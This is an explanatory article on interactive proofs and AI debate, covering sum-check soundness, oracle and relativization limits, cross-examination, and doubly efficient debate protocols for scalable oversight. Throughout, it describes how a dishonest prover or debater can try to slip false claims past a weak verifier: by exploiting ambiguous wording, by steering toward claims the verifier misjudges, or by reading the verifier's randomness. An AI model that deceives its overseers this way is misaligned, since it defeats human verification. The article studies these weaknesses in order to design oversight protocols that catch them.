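# Guarantees against a dishonest prover in AI debate and prover–verifier games

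## What does it mean for a proof system to be safe against a lying prover?

An interactive proof lets a party with little computing power check a claim from a party with far more, without having to trust the stronger party. The strong party is called the prover and the weak one the verifier, and both are algorithms. The verifier sends questions, some of them random, and the prover answers them. The verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, and László Babai introduced a close relative the same year. For most of its history, the subject was part of cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require.

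Researchers in AI safety have since borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs because they face a similar mismatch in strength between prover and verifier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be right, and what counts as right is a matter of human judgement, but paying experts to read the whole document for one training signal would cost far too much. Interactive proofs suggest having the model defend its draft in an exchange that a person can judge from a small part of the text. The theory does not require the model to be honest. Its guarantees are easiest to see in their original setting, where the claims are mathematical and the verifier is a fixed program.

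### Completeness and soundness

Let L be the set of true claims of some kind, such as correct statements of the form "this polynomial sums to that number". The verifier V may toss coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. An interactive proof for L must meet two conditions.

- **Completeness:** there is a prover P, the honest one, such that for every x in L, Pr[V accepts x after talking with P] ≥ 1 − δ_c.
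- **Soundness:** for every x outside L and for every prover P\*, Pr[V accepts x after talking with P\*] ≤ δ_s.

Both probabilities are taken over the verifier's coin tosses. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) allows each error, δ_c and δ_s, to be as large as 1/3, a figure chosen only by convention.

Completeness concerns a single prover strategy, which the protocol's designer specifies in advance. It could not hold for every prover, because a prover that sends gibberish will fail to establish even a true claim. Soundness concerns every possible strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of. If soundness required only that some prover fail to establish false claims, it would be worthless, because the gibberish prover would be enough to satisfy it.

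The designer fixes V before P\* ranges over all possible opponents, so a dishonest prover may study the verifier's program and tailor its lies to it. The condition would be far weaker if the order were reversed (for every dishonest prover there is some verifier that catches it), since the verifier could then be a different program for each prover. Soundness also has to be proved, because it covers every dishonest prover and experiments can test only some of them.

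Using randomness does not improve a prover's best chance of success. Thaler points out that if a prover that tosses coins succeeds with probability p, at least one fixed outcome of those coins would let it succeed with probability p or more. A prover could use that outcome every time.

### A lie about a sum

The sum-check protocol shows how to prove a guarantee that holds against every possible lying prover. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) developed the technique for the permanent, a relative of the determinant that is very hard to compute. The version below, for sums of polynomials, is the one textbooks now teach.

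Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ (modulo 101),

where "modulo 101" means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Its values on the four 0/1 inputs are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 2, so the true sum is 3. A dishonest prover claims that it is 4.

In the first round the verifier asks for the sum with x₁ left open, as a polynomial in one variable. The true answer is

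s₁(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 2X = 3X.

The verifier checks that the answer has degree at most 1 and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. The true polynomial's values add up to 0 + 3 = 3, so a prover that claimed 4 would be caught immediately if it sent that polynomial. To pass the check, it has to send a different straight line, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4.

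The verifier now sends the prover a random number r₁ between 0 and 100. If the false line and the true one agree at r₁, the prover can answer honestly from there on. Otherwise, it has a new false claim to defend. Here the difference between the lines, 3X − (2X + 1) = X − 1, is zero only at X = 1, where both lines have the value 3. Any other false line would also agree with the true one at no more than one point, because the difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most 1 is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 1, which has at most one root modulo a prime. So at most one of the 101 possible values of r₁ helps the prover.

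Suppose r₁ = 5. The prover's line gives 2·5 + 1 = 11, while the true value is 15, so in the second round the prover must defend the false claim that g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 11. The true polynomial is s₂(X) = g(5,X) = 5X + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, so the prover must again send a different polynomial. It sends X + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 6, and passes the check. The verifier then draws r₂ = 7, where the prover's line gives 12. The verifier now evaluates g for the first and only time, finds that g(5,7) = 35 + 5 = 40, and rejects. It would have accepted only if it had drawn r₂ = 0, where X + 5 and 5X + 5 are equal.

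The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping in each round, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. (The prover above succeeds with almost exactly that probability, 1 − (100/101)² = 201/10,201.) For a polynomial with v variables and degree at most d in each, over a number system F with |F| elements, the same reasoning gives a soundness error of at most vd/|F|. An honest prover sends the true polynomials and always passes every check, so completeness is perfect.

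Without the limit on degree, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that agrees with 3X everywhere except at X = 0, where it takes whatever value makes the total 4, and the lie would get through the first round 100 times in 101. It is just as important that the prover choose its line before learning r₁. Otherwise it could make the two lines cross at r₁, for every r₁ except 51. Thaler concludes more generally that if the prover can predict the verifier's messages, the interaction adds nothing, and the prover might as well write out the whole conversation in advance.

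The verifier must also be able to evaluate g at the random point. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, works through a case modulo 7 where a cheating prover passes the check in every round and fails only at this last step. The step is easy in that example because g is a short formula, but it becomes hard when g depends on human judgement, since a person can judge a real contract but not the "input" (5, 7).

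The protocol saves no work on four inputs, but it does as the number of variables grows. With 50 variables, the sum has 2⁵⁰ terms, more than a million billion, while the verifier needs only 50 short rounds and one evaluation of g. If g has degree 1 in each variable and the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about 2¹²⁸, a size common in cryptography, the chance that a lie goes undetected is less than one in 10³⁶.

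The prover gains nothing by telling a smaller lie. A claim of 4 is as likely to be caught as a claim of 50, because any false polynomial agrees with the true one at only one point. This depends on exact arithmetic. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the protocol to the rounded arithmetic that computers use for most numerical work. There, the guarantee depends on how large the initial error is compared with the tolerance that the verifier allows, so small lies are harder to catch than large ones.

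### Making the error small

If a 2% chance of accepting a falsehood is too high, the verifier can use a larger prime or repeat the protocol. With repetition, the verifier runs the protocol k times with fresh random numbers and accepts only if every run succeeds. The error falls to (2/101)ᵏ, which is about 1 in 2,550 for two runs and about three in a billion for five. Remembering earlier runs and adapting to them does not help the prover, because the bound of 2/101 holds in each run whatever the prover does.

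When the honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier cannot require every run to succeed, so it takes a majority vote instead. If in each run it accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, the chance that the majority of n runs is wrong is at most e^(−n/18), by a standard inequality for sums of independent trials. With 180 runs, that chance is below 1 in 20,000. The runs can also take place in parallel. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use parallel copies of a protocol to lower the error without adding rounds.

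Repetition reduces only the error that comes from unlucky coin tosses. If a verifier accepts a false claim whatever the tosses, it will accept that claim on every repetition. Soundness in the strict sense rules out such errors, but they remain possible for a verifier that has not been proven sound.

### How much a weak verifier can check

Sums of polynomials matter because many other questions reduce to them. You can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "y and z" with yz, "not y" with 1 − y, and "y or z" with y + z − yz. Summing that polynomial over all 0/1 inputs counts the assignments that make the formula true. For "x₁ or x₂", the polynomial's four values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the count is 3.

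Sum-check lets a prover show that a formula has no solution, which no ordinary short proof is known to do in general. A prover can show that a formula has a solution by exhibiting one, but has nothing similar to exhibit when there is none. With sum-check, the prover instead claims that the number of solutions is 0 and defends the claim round by round, using a prime large enough that a nonzero count cannot wrap around to 0. Lund and colleagues report that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs were not much more powerful than static ones, and that their result went against this belief.

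Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, then extended the technique to prove that the problems with an interactive proof (the class IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). *Lecture Notes 22*, a course handout, dates the two announcements to December 1989, thirteen days apart. PSPACE includes questions such as which player can force a win in a game with a moderate number of moves, where a direct search may have to go through exponentially many lines of play.

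One half of the equation is fairly easy to prove. Interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can work through the tree of possible conversations one branch at a time and compute the best success rate any prover could achieve. The surprising half is that a verifier limited to polynomial time can get reliable answers to any question in PSPACE from a prover of unlimited power that may be doing its best to deceive. The verifier protects itself by making random choices that the prover cannot foresee, on a problem rewritten so that a single lie causes errors at nearly every point the verifier might check.

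The theorem doesn't limit how much computation the prover needs. According to Thaler, the honest prover's running time in the protocol for counting solutions grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. That growth is feasible for an all-powerful prover but not for a real one, honest or not.

### Which provers, and which claims

Statistical soundness holds against every prover, including those with unlimited computing power. Since real provers have limited computing power, cryptographers often settle for computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. A protocol with this weaker property is called an argument rather than a proof. In an argument, convincing "proofs" of false claims may well exist, but finding one would require breaking a piece of cryptography, for example by finding two documents with the same digital fingerprint. Researchers believe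 this is infeasible.

Computational soundness allows shorter exchanges and less work for the verifier, but it requires assumptions about the prover. A computationally sound protocol is safe as long as the cryptographic assumption holds and the prover's resources stay within the assumed range, whereas a statistically sound one is just as safe against a prover a million times faster than expected. Chen and colleagues, who design protocols of both kinds for AI oversight, note that in the computational case a malicious prover's chance of success depends on its running time. I think this limit is hardly a worry for present systems when the cryptography is well tested, but it becomes one if the assumed hard problem is less well studied.

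A second weakening concerns the claims rather than the provers. Soundness as defined above is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for each false claim separately. An average-case guarantee holds only on average over some distribution of claims, and it is much weaker when an adversary can influence which claims come up. Suppose there are a million false claims and a verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of them on average. That average is the same whether every claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing or a particular thousand claims pass every time. In the second case, a prover that can find those claims and steer the conversation towards them will never be caught.

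For some problems, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to build a procedure that is right on every input with high probability. Lund and colleagues describe how to do this for the permanent of a matrix. The procedure draws a line through the matrix of interest in a random direction. The other points on the line are random matrices, on which the program is probably right. The permanent along the line is a low-degree polynomial, so a handful of those values determines the permanent of the original matrix. Judgements about whether a contract is fair have no such algebraic structure that anyone knows of, so good average performance on them gives no similar route to a guarantee for each case.

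Completeness and soundness need not be equally strict. Chen and colleagues mention "self-proving models", which learn to prove their own answers to a verifier. For these models, completeness holds only on average over inputs, while soundness keeps its standard form. This suits safety because rejecting a correct answer (a completeness failure) is less dangerous than accepting a wrong one (a soundness failure).

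### Incentives are a different kind of guarantee

Some of the newer protocols for AI instead offer guarantees about incentives, such as that an honest prover does best or that training will settle on honest play. These guarantees come from game theory, where two concepts are easy to confuse. A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the other player does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other plays a best response to it.

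In the following invented game, the verifier either checks a claim or trusts it, and the prover either answers honestly or lies. The first number in each cell is the verifier's payoff and the second is the prover's.

| | Prover is honest | Prover lies |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Verifier trusts | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Honesty is not a dominant strategy for the prover. The prover gets 2 for honesty whether or not the verifier checks, while lying gets it 0 if the verifier checks and 3 if the verifier trusts it. If the verifier commits first to trusting, the prover lies and the verifier gets 0. If it commits first to checking, the prover is honest and the verifier gets 2. "Check, honest" is therefore the Stackelberg equilibrium when these are the only two commitments available. The verifier can do better by committing to check at random slightly more than one time in three,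 which is enough to make honesty the prover's better choice.

The equilibrium depends on the commitment. Once the prover is honest, the verifier would rather trust it (3 instead of 2), and a prover that expects this will go back to lying. Making honesty dominant requires changing the payoffs. If a lie the verifier accepts earned the prover 1 instead of 3, perhaps because of a later penalty, honesty would be better for the prover in both rows, so the prover would not have to predict what the verifier does.

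Soundness requires fewer assumptions than either. In an interactive proof, as in a Stackelberg game, the verifier commits to a program that the prover can see before moving, but the bound on false acceptances holds for every reply, not just the best one. It requires no payoff table and no assumption that the prover is rational or wants anything. A claim about equilibrium requires both. It also requires that the players have found the equilibrium, which for a trained model depends on the training, and that the verifier has actually committed to its program, which a verifier that is still learning has not done.

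### What soundness does not assert

The bound limits the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. The probability that an accepted claim is false also depends on what provers choose to claim. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 claims put to the sum-check verifier above are false, and that each false claim has the maximum 2/101 chance of being accepted. The verifier will accept about 20 false claims along with the 10 true ones, so about two thirds of the claims it accepts will be false even though the protocol has met its guarantee. Avoiding this requires a much smaller error, which repeating the protocol achieves here with little extra work.

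Rejection proves little about whether a claim is true. Completeness guarantees acceptance of a true claim only if the prover follows the honest strategy, so a prover that knows a claim is true can still get it rejected by answering badly. Soundness does not force an unwilling prover to reveal what it knows.

The guarantee also covers only the claim as written. If the formula doesn't capture what its author meant, the verifier will accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. The guarantee assumes that the prover can affect the verifier only through its messages. The figure of 2/101 would not apply to a prover that could read the verifier's random numbers in advance or alter the program that compares 12 with 40.

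Soundness also guarantees nothing about the prover's motives. When a claim is true, a prover that was willing to lie can send the same messages as one that would never lie, and the verifier accepts both. The verifier learns that the sum is 3, but not whether the prover is trustworthy or what it will do after the exchange.

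## Why do the classical results fail with a human judge, and what does a second prover restore?

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier computes g(5,7) itself. It cannot do this when g represents a person's opinion of a contract, and without this step the soundness bound fails. Debate, a protocol in which a second prover attacks the first prover's claims, restores most of the lost guarantee but requires stronger assumptions about the provers.

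### Human judgement as an oracle

Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. Let x₁ be 1 if the first clause is included and 0 if not, and define x₂ the same way for the second. A lawyer can read any of the four possible drafts and judge it fair (1) or unfair (0). She would judge every draft fair except the one with both clauses. A prover claims to know how many of the drafts are fair, and the verifier wants to check the number with sum-check.

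The verifier then needs a polynomial that agrees with the lawyer on the four drafts. Only one has degree at most 1 in each variable, namely 1 − x₁x₂, and its value at (5,7) is −34, or 67 modulo 101. A verifier that does not know this formula has to build the value from the lawyer's answers on the drafts (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1):

24·1 − 28·1 − 30·1 + 35·0 = −34.

None of the four weights is zero, so changing any one answer changes the total, and the verifier must ask the lawyer about every draft. With 50 optional clauses, it would have to ask about 2⁵⁰ drafts, and sum-check was supposed to avoid that work. The verifier cannot take the value from the prover because it does not trust the prover, and it cannot ask the lawyer about the point (5,7) because no draft corresponds to that point.

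Complexity theorists call a black box that anyone can question but nobody can look inside an oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, models human judgement as an oracle: a person can judge each step of a long computation carried out by an AI system. In its simplest form, the model assumes that the person answers every question and always gives the same answer to the same question, but it assumes nothing about how she reaches her answers.

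A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Most results in complexity theory relativise. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sum-check technique, wrote on his blog Computational Complexity (2006) that nearly all known techniques for time classes do, apart from the algebraic ones behind interactive proofs. IP = PSPACE is the best-known exception. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) traced the failure to the polynomials and proved that IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle also gives the values of its polynomial at points like (5,7). A single prover would be enough if the lawyer could reply "67" there and reply just as consistently at every other such point.

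### The answer that nobody asks for

In the 1980s Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims of the form "no item on this list has the property" have no interactive proof. They conjectured that some such claims have no interactive proof even without an oracle, but the sum-check protocol refuted this conjecture in 1989. The oracle result still stood, and *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that it is typical. If a coin toss fixes each of the oracle's answers, with probability 1 some problem in PSPACE has no interactive proof relative to that oracle.

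In their argument, the oracle answers yes or no to every 50-bit string, and the claim is that the number of yes answers is odd. Given enough time, a machine with very little memory can settle this by going through the strings and keeping count, but a verifier with time for only a million questions cannot. There are about 10¹⁵ strings, so for at least one of them, q, the chance that the verifier asks about it is below one in a billion.

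Suppose the claim is true and an honest prover gets the verifier to accept it with probability 2/3. If only the oracle's answer at q changes, the claim becomes false. A dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest one would have sent before the change, and the verifier won't detect the change unless it happens to ask about q. It therefore accepts a false claim with probability almost 2/3, but soundness allows at most 1/3. The argument applies to every verifier with such a budget, however it chooses its questions.

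Chang and colleagues prove the same failure for claims that something has no exceptions, such as "no clause in this contract is unfair". Sum-check had made it possible to prove that a formula has no solution, but that ability disappears for almost every oracle. The failure also extends to systems where the verifier separately questions several cooperating provers. For oversight, adding provers is therefore not enough if they are on the same side.

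IP = PSPACE still holds relative to some oracles, such as one that solves PSPACE problems. The theorem therefore rules out only a general method that would work for every judge treated as a black box. It does not prove that a single prover could never convince a human judge, or rule out protocols with weaker guarantees or stronger assumptions.

### Should safety results have to relativise?

Irving concluded in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that interactive proof schemes are interesting for safety only if they relativise. You can ask a human judge questions, but you cannot write her judgement down as a circuit or extend it to a polynomial. If a theorem's proof needs that circuit, nobody can run the protocol with her. This requirement favours debate over a single prover, since both reach PSPACE when the judge is a known program, but only debate still does when the judge is an oracle.

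Fortnow warns against using random oracles to draw conclusions about the ordinary world, where there is no oracle, and the history of IP = PSPACE supports him. The warning has less force here because the black box is part of the situation the theory has to describe. A better objection is that human judgement is nothing like a series of coin tosses. Someone who finds a clause unfair will usually find a near copy of it unfair too, and a protocol might be able to exploit such regularities if anyone could state them precisely enough to use in a proof. The requirement is also less compelling when a trained network replaces the person, because the network's code is available.

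I would treat Irving's condition as a good rule of thumb for human judges, but as a necessary condition at most. An oracle that everyone can consult models how little people can spell out about their own judgement, but it leaves out the limits of the machines that argue before them.

### Debate as a game with two kinds of move

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper's theoretical analysis replaces the human with a polynomial-time program H and allows the debaters, here called Alice and Bob, unlimited computing power.

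The central theorem comes from reading a logical formula as a game. Consider a claim about a contract: there is a wording x such that, for every way y of exploiting it, there is a remedy z that leaves an acceptable outcome. In symbols,

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z),

where φ(x, y, z) is the judge's verdict on one wording, one abuse and one remedy. Alice defends the claim and picks the values that follow "there exists". Bob attacks it and picks the values that follow "for all". Alice proposes a wording, Bob finds an abuse, Alice answers with a remedy, and the judge rules on that single combination.

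If the claim is true, Alice has a wording that leaves the rest of the formula true, and for whatever abuse Bob chooses she has a remedy that works. If it is false, every wording she proposes leaves a false statement, so Bob has an abuse for which no remedy works. The same reasoning goes through for any number of alternating moves, and it gives two guarantees:

- **When the claim is true,** Alice has a strategy that wins against every possible Bob.
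- **When the claim is false,** Bob has a strategy that wins against every possible Alice.

Debate involves no coin tosses and has no error probability. With a fixed number of moves, it covers one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, because every PSPACE question can be translated into a quantified Boolean formula. For a formula with 50 yes/no variables, the judge checks only one of the 2⁵⁰ possible assignments.

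This argument doesn't depend on the internal structure of φ. The judge evaluates φ only on an actual wording, abuse and remedy, never at a point like (5,7). If φ includes questions to a person, they are about things she can read. The only other step is translating PSPACE questions into formulas, and according to Fortnow's paper, this also works with an oracle: formulas that contain calls to the oracle capture everything a PSPACE machine with that oracle can decide, and the translation itself needs no access to the oracle. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, had already stated the equality between debate and PSPACE for every oracle. Their entire proof reads "By simulation." One condition is that the machine's questions to the oracle must fit in its polynomial memory.

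### What the opponent contributes

Irving and colleagues give a protocol for counting primes that illustrates the opponent's role. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims seven. The judge asks her to split the total, and she reports four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. These add up to her false total, so at least one count must be wrong, and Bob points to the second. Alice then reports one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again points to the second range. She splits that into one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks 14–15, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. After four additions, the judge needs only one test, which shows that 15 = 3 × 5.

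The same protocol can handle the claim that the single prover could not prove, with "is prime" replaced by "gets a yes from the oracle". Alice states how many of the 2⁵⁰ strings get a yes, Bob chooses which half to pursue in each of 50 halvings, and the judge asks the oracle one question. A change to the answer at q no longer goes unnoticed, because Bob knows the new answer, sees that Alice's total is off by one, and leads the judge to q.

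Suppose an argument has a million steps, all written out, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who picks a step at random for each check needs a million checks on average to find the error, and about three million for a 95% chance of finding it. If an opponent who knows where the error is names the step, she needs only one check. If there are too many steps to write out, the opponent can still lead her to the error in 20 halvings, each time picking the half that contains it.

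Sum-check can rely on random checks because its polynomial spreads an error widely enough that they are likely to catch it. Without the polynomial, the error stays in one place, where random checks are likely to miss it, so the judge depends on a second prover who can find it.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The mathematics predates its use in AI safety. In their 1981 paper on alternation, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer proved that polynomial-time machines that switch between "there exists" and "for all" choices decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Debate = PSPACE is essentially this theorem with a player assigned to each type of choice. Irving and colleagues prove their version in two lines from a textbook result and call the link to machine learning an analogy.

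Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied competing provers in 1997. In their games the verifier may talk to each prover in private, and with many rounds it can decide any problem solvable in exponential time. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum later designed "refereed delegation" for cloud computing. A client with a weak machine sends the same program to several servers. If their answers differ, the client uses binary search to find the first step where their computations differ, and carries out that step itself. The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest.

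Russell and Sundaram report an early theorem by Anne Condon and colleagues that a judge with a few random bits can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the debate is. The proof also uses algebra, and Russell and Sundaram show that the result does not relativise. Relative to a random oracle, with probability 1, a judge who reads at most nᵏ bits of the debate, where n is the question's length and k is any constant, cannot decide all of PSPACE.

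### Cross-examination

Halving works only if Alice can describe the midpoint of a computation in a message that the judge could read. *Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI, describes what happens when she cannot. In their debates between people on tricky physics questions, dishonest debaters kept using ambiguous words to escape refutation. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement" increases and the water spills over. The debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent attacked the sinking, and the ice and air together if the opponent attacked the spilling. The same problem arises in the formal setting when a computation's state is longer than the whole transcript. Alice's short description of the midpoint then fits a huge number of exact states, and she can pick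 a convenient one after Bob has chosen which half to attack.

Their remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy cannot see what has happened since. If the copies answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed to every detail at the start, and Bob can challenge the false one. If their answers conflict, he can show the judge two that contradict each other. A real debater's answers may vary from copy to copy, so the argument requires only that each detail have a majority answer, which Bob can find by asking several times.

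In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The judge sees only a few pieces of such a solution. László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that cooperating provers also reach NEXP, but their proof uses polynomials and fails for almost every oracle. Cross-examination doesn't need polynomials, but it does need Bob to play optimally against Alice. He must also know how her copies would answer, which is plausible if the two debaters are copies of one model. Barnes and colleagues add, based on informal trials, that cross-examination "seems to help in practice".

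### How much does the judge have to read?

A polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long transcript, and human time is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count only the bits the judge reads, not the length of the transcript. Their "debate query complexity" of a yes/no function is the smallest number of bits, from the input and transcript together, that a judge can read and still always reach the right answer when one debater is honest.

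Suppose a circuit of a million logic gates computes the function. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts or names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which take one bit each. The total is 23 bits, and in general the judge reads at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 bits.

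The lower bound comes from counting the positions the judge could read. Her first reading is at a fixed position. Depending on what she has read so far, her second is at one of at most two positions, her third at one of at most four, and so on. With ℓ readings, she can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 positions. If the function depends on all n input bits, she must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge toss coins and err a third of the time lowers this bound by only 3.

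The main theorem extends the gate-by-gate method to debates. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate, then Alice writes out the judge's computation on the transcript and Bob points to a mistake in it. The functions a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra information that depends only on the input's length.

The bounds are so close that improving the lower one would be a breakthrough. If someone proved that an explicit problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits, the upper bound would imply that its circuits have at least 8n gates. After decades of work, the best such bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

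The paper also states that a million-bit input needs only around 20 readings, whatever the complexity of the problem, but this is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit grows as n², it has 10¹² gates and the judge may need 43 readings, which is still very few.

The gap is larger when the judge is a person, because the gate-by-gate method requires a circuit for her judgement, and nobody has one. Each appeal to her judgement can be treated as a special gate, but she must read the entire question to check that gate, and a single page of a contract has far more than 43 bits. Russell and Sundaram's negative result relies on such cases, because their proof uses oracle questions much longer than the judge is allowed to read. So the number of places she visits probably stays logarithmic, but the amount she reads there probably does not. Brown-Cohen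 and colleagues list the effect of human value judgements on the budget as an open problem.

### Unlimited debaters, one of them honest

All these theorems assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the honest one needs it. To catch Alice's false total over 2⁵⁰ strings, Bob must know the true count in whichever half he attacks. If the oracle is a person, Bob must know how that person would answer about 10¹⁵ questions that nobody will ever ask. The doubly efficient protocols that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023 aim to keep the honest debater to polynomial time.

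The guarantee against lying is also weaker than soundness in sum-check. If Bob plays the honest strategy, a false claim fails whatever Alice does, but otherwise it can succeed. If Bob had pointed to the range below 8 in the example, Alice could have reported true counts from then on, passed the final test and won with a total of seven, without the judge seeing any error. The zero-sum payoff is meant to deter Bob from playing this way, since he loses, but it works only if he wants to win and can find the flaw. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

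## How does doubly efficient debate keep honesty affordable?

A guarantee is of little use for real systems if it relies on an honest debater who can work out how a person would answer 10¹⁵ questions, because no machine can do that. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the honest debater a time limit. In their protocols, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Debate between unlimited provers covers all of PSPACE, but with this time limit it covers only questions that a program can settle in a polynomial number of steps, T, where each step is either mechanical or a judgement that a person could make.

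The paper's example is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's plan is to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, pool the results with a standard statistical model, and measure how much the studies differ. The plan is the program M, and the literature is its input x. Most steps are mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so the program consults the oracle for that step. Suppose the search finds 4,000 studies. To check an AI system's work directly, experts would have to judge all of them.

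### A time limit for the honest side only

In the paper's definition, a debate protocol consists of three programs: A and B for the two honest debaters, and V for the verifier. A and B run in time P_time. V runs in time V_time and asks the oracle at most q questions. The protocol decides a set L of true claims with completeness c (above 1/2) and soundness s (below 1/2) if it meets two conditions.

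- **Completeness:** for every x in L and every opponent B′, however long B′ computes, V accepts x after a debate between A and B′ with probability at least c.
- **Soundness:** for every x outside L and every opponent A′, however long A′ computes, V accepts x after a debate between A′ and B with probability at most s.

The limit P_time applies to A and B but not to A′ and B′. Cryptographic arguments, by contrast, are sound only against a liar with limited time. A debate protocol is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial in the length of x, V_time is at most linear in the length of x and the length of a single oracle query, and q grows more slowly than the length of x, or ideally not at all.

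The debaters and the verifier can all consult the oracle. The verifier does this by asking real people, while a debater predicts what people would say and may lie about the prediction. Only the verifier's questions take up human time, so the human time needed for one training debate depends on q, the number of questions the verifier asks.

Once Alice and Bob are trained, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The theorems assume a verifier that can still ask people, so they do not cover this stage. Its safety depends on whether Bob has learned to object when he should.

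The paper gives three protocols. In them, S is the amount of memory the program uses, l is the length of a question to the oracle, and K measures how sensitive the program is to changes in its judges.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection (Theorem 5.1) | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full transcript (Theorem 5.3) | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
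| Noisy judge (Theorem 6.2) | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The O(…) notation hides constant factors, and in the protocol for a noisy judge they are enormous.

### Bisection

Suppose the meta-analysis takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". She writes down the program's state at the halfway point, meaning everything it needs in order to continue, such as the verdicts so far and the half-filled table of results. The debate then proceeds by halving, as in the prime-counting example. Bob picks a half that contains an error, Alice writes down the state at its midpoint, and after 20 rounds the verifier checks the one step that remains, with one question to a person if the step is a judgement. (The printed protocol has the two halves swapped in Bob's move, an evident slip that the proof does not share.)

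Alice runs the program once. Bob reruns each disputed stretch, and because each is half as long as the last, his total is only about 2T steps. The verifier has more to read, since it must check that every state Alice wrote down is valid. If the notes for the meta-analysis fill 100 pages, the verifier must read 2,000 pages to check 20 states.

Even so, this compares well with the best single-prover protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite. The verifier's time in that protocol grows as S², and the protocol does not work with a black-box judge.

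### One wrong step in a full transcript

Cross-examination removes most of this reading. Alice writes out the whole run of the program, including her verdict on each of the 4,000 studies. Bob names one step and the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step. If Bob disputes the verdict on study 1,207, one expert reads only that study.

If the true answer is "no" and Alice's transcript ends in "yes", some entry must differ from the true run. Bob finds the first such entry by running the program himself and comparing. All earlier entries are correct, so this one does not follow from them and the verifier will reject it. If the transcript is correct, every step passes the check, whichever one Bob names. The honest side therefore always wins, so c = 1 and s = 0.

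Unlimited computing power does not help Alice win with a false claim, because she would need a transcript that ends in "yes" and has no wrong step, and no such transcript exists. Bob only has to redo the work, which takes him about as long as it would take Alice to do it honestly, so he doesn't need to outwit her or search through possible arguments.

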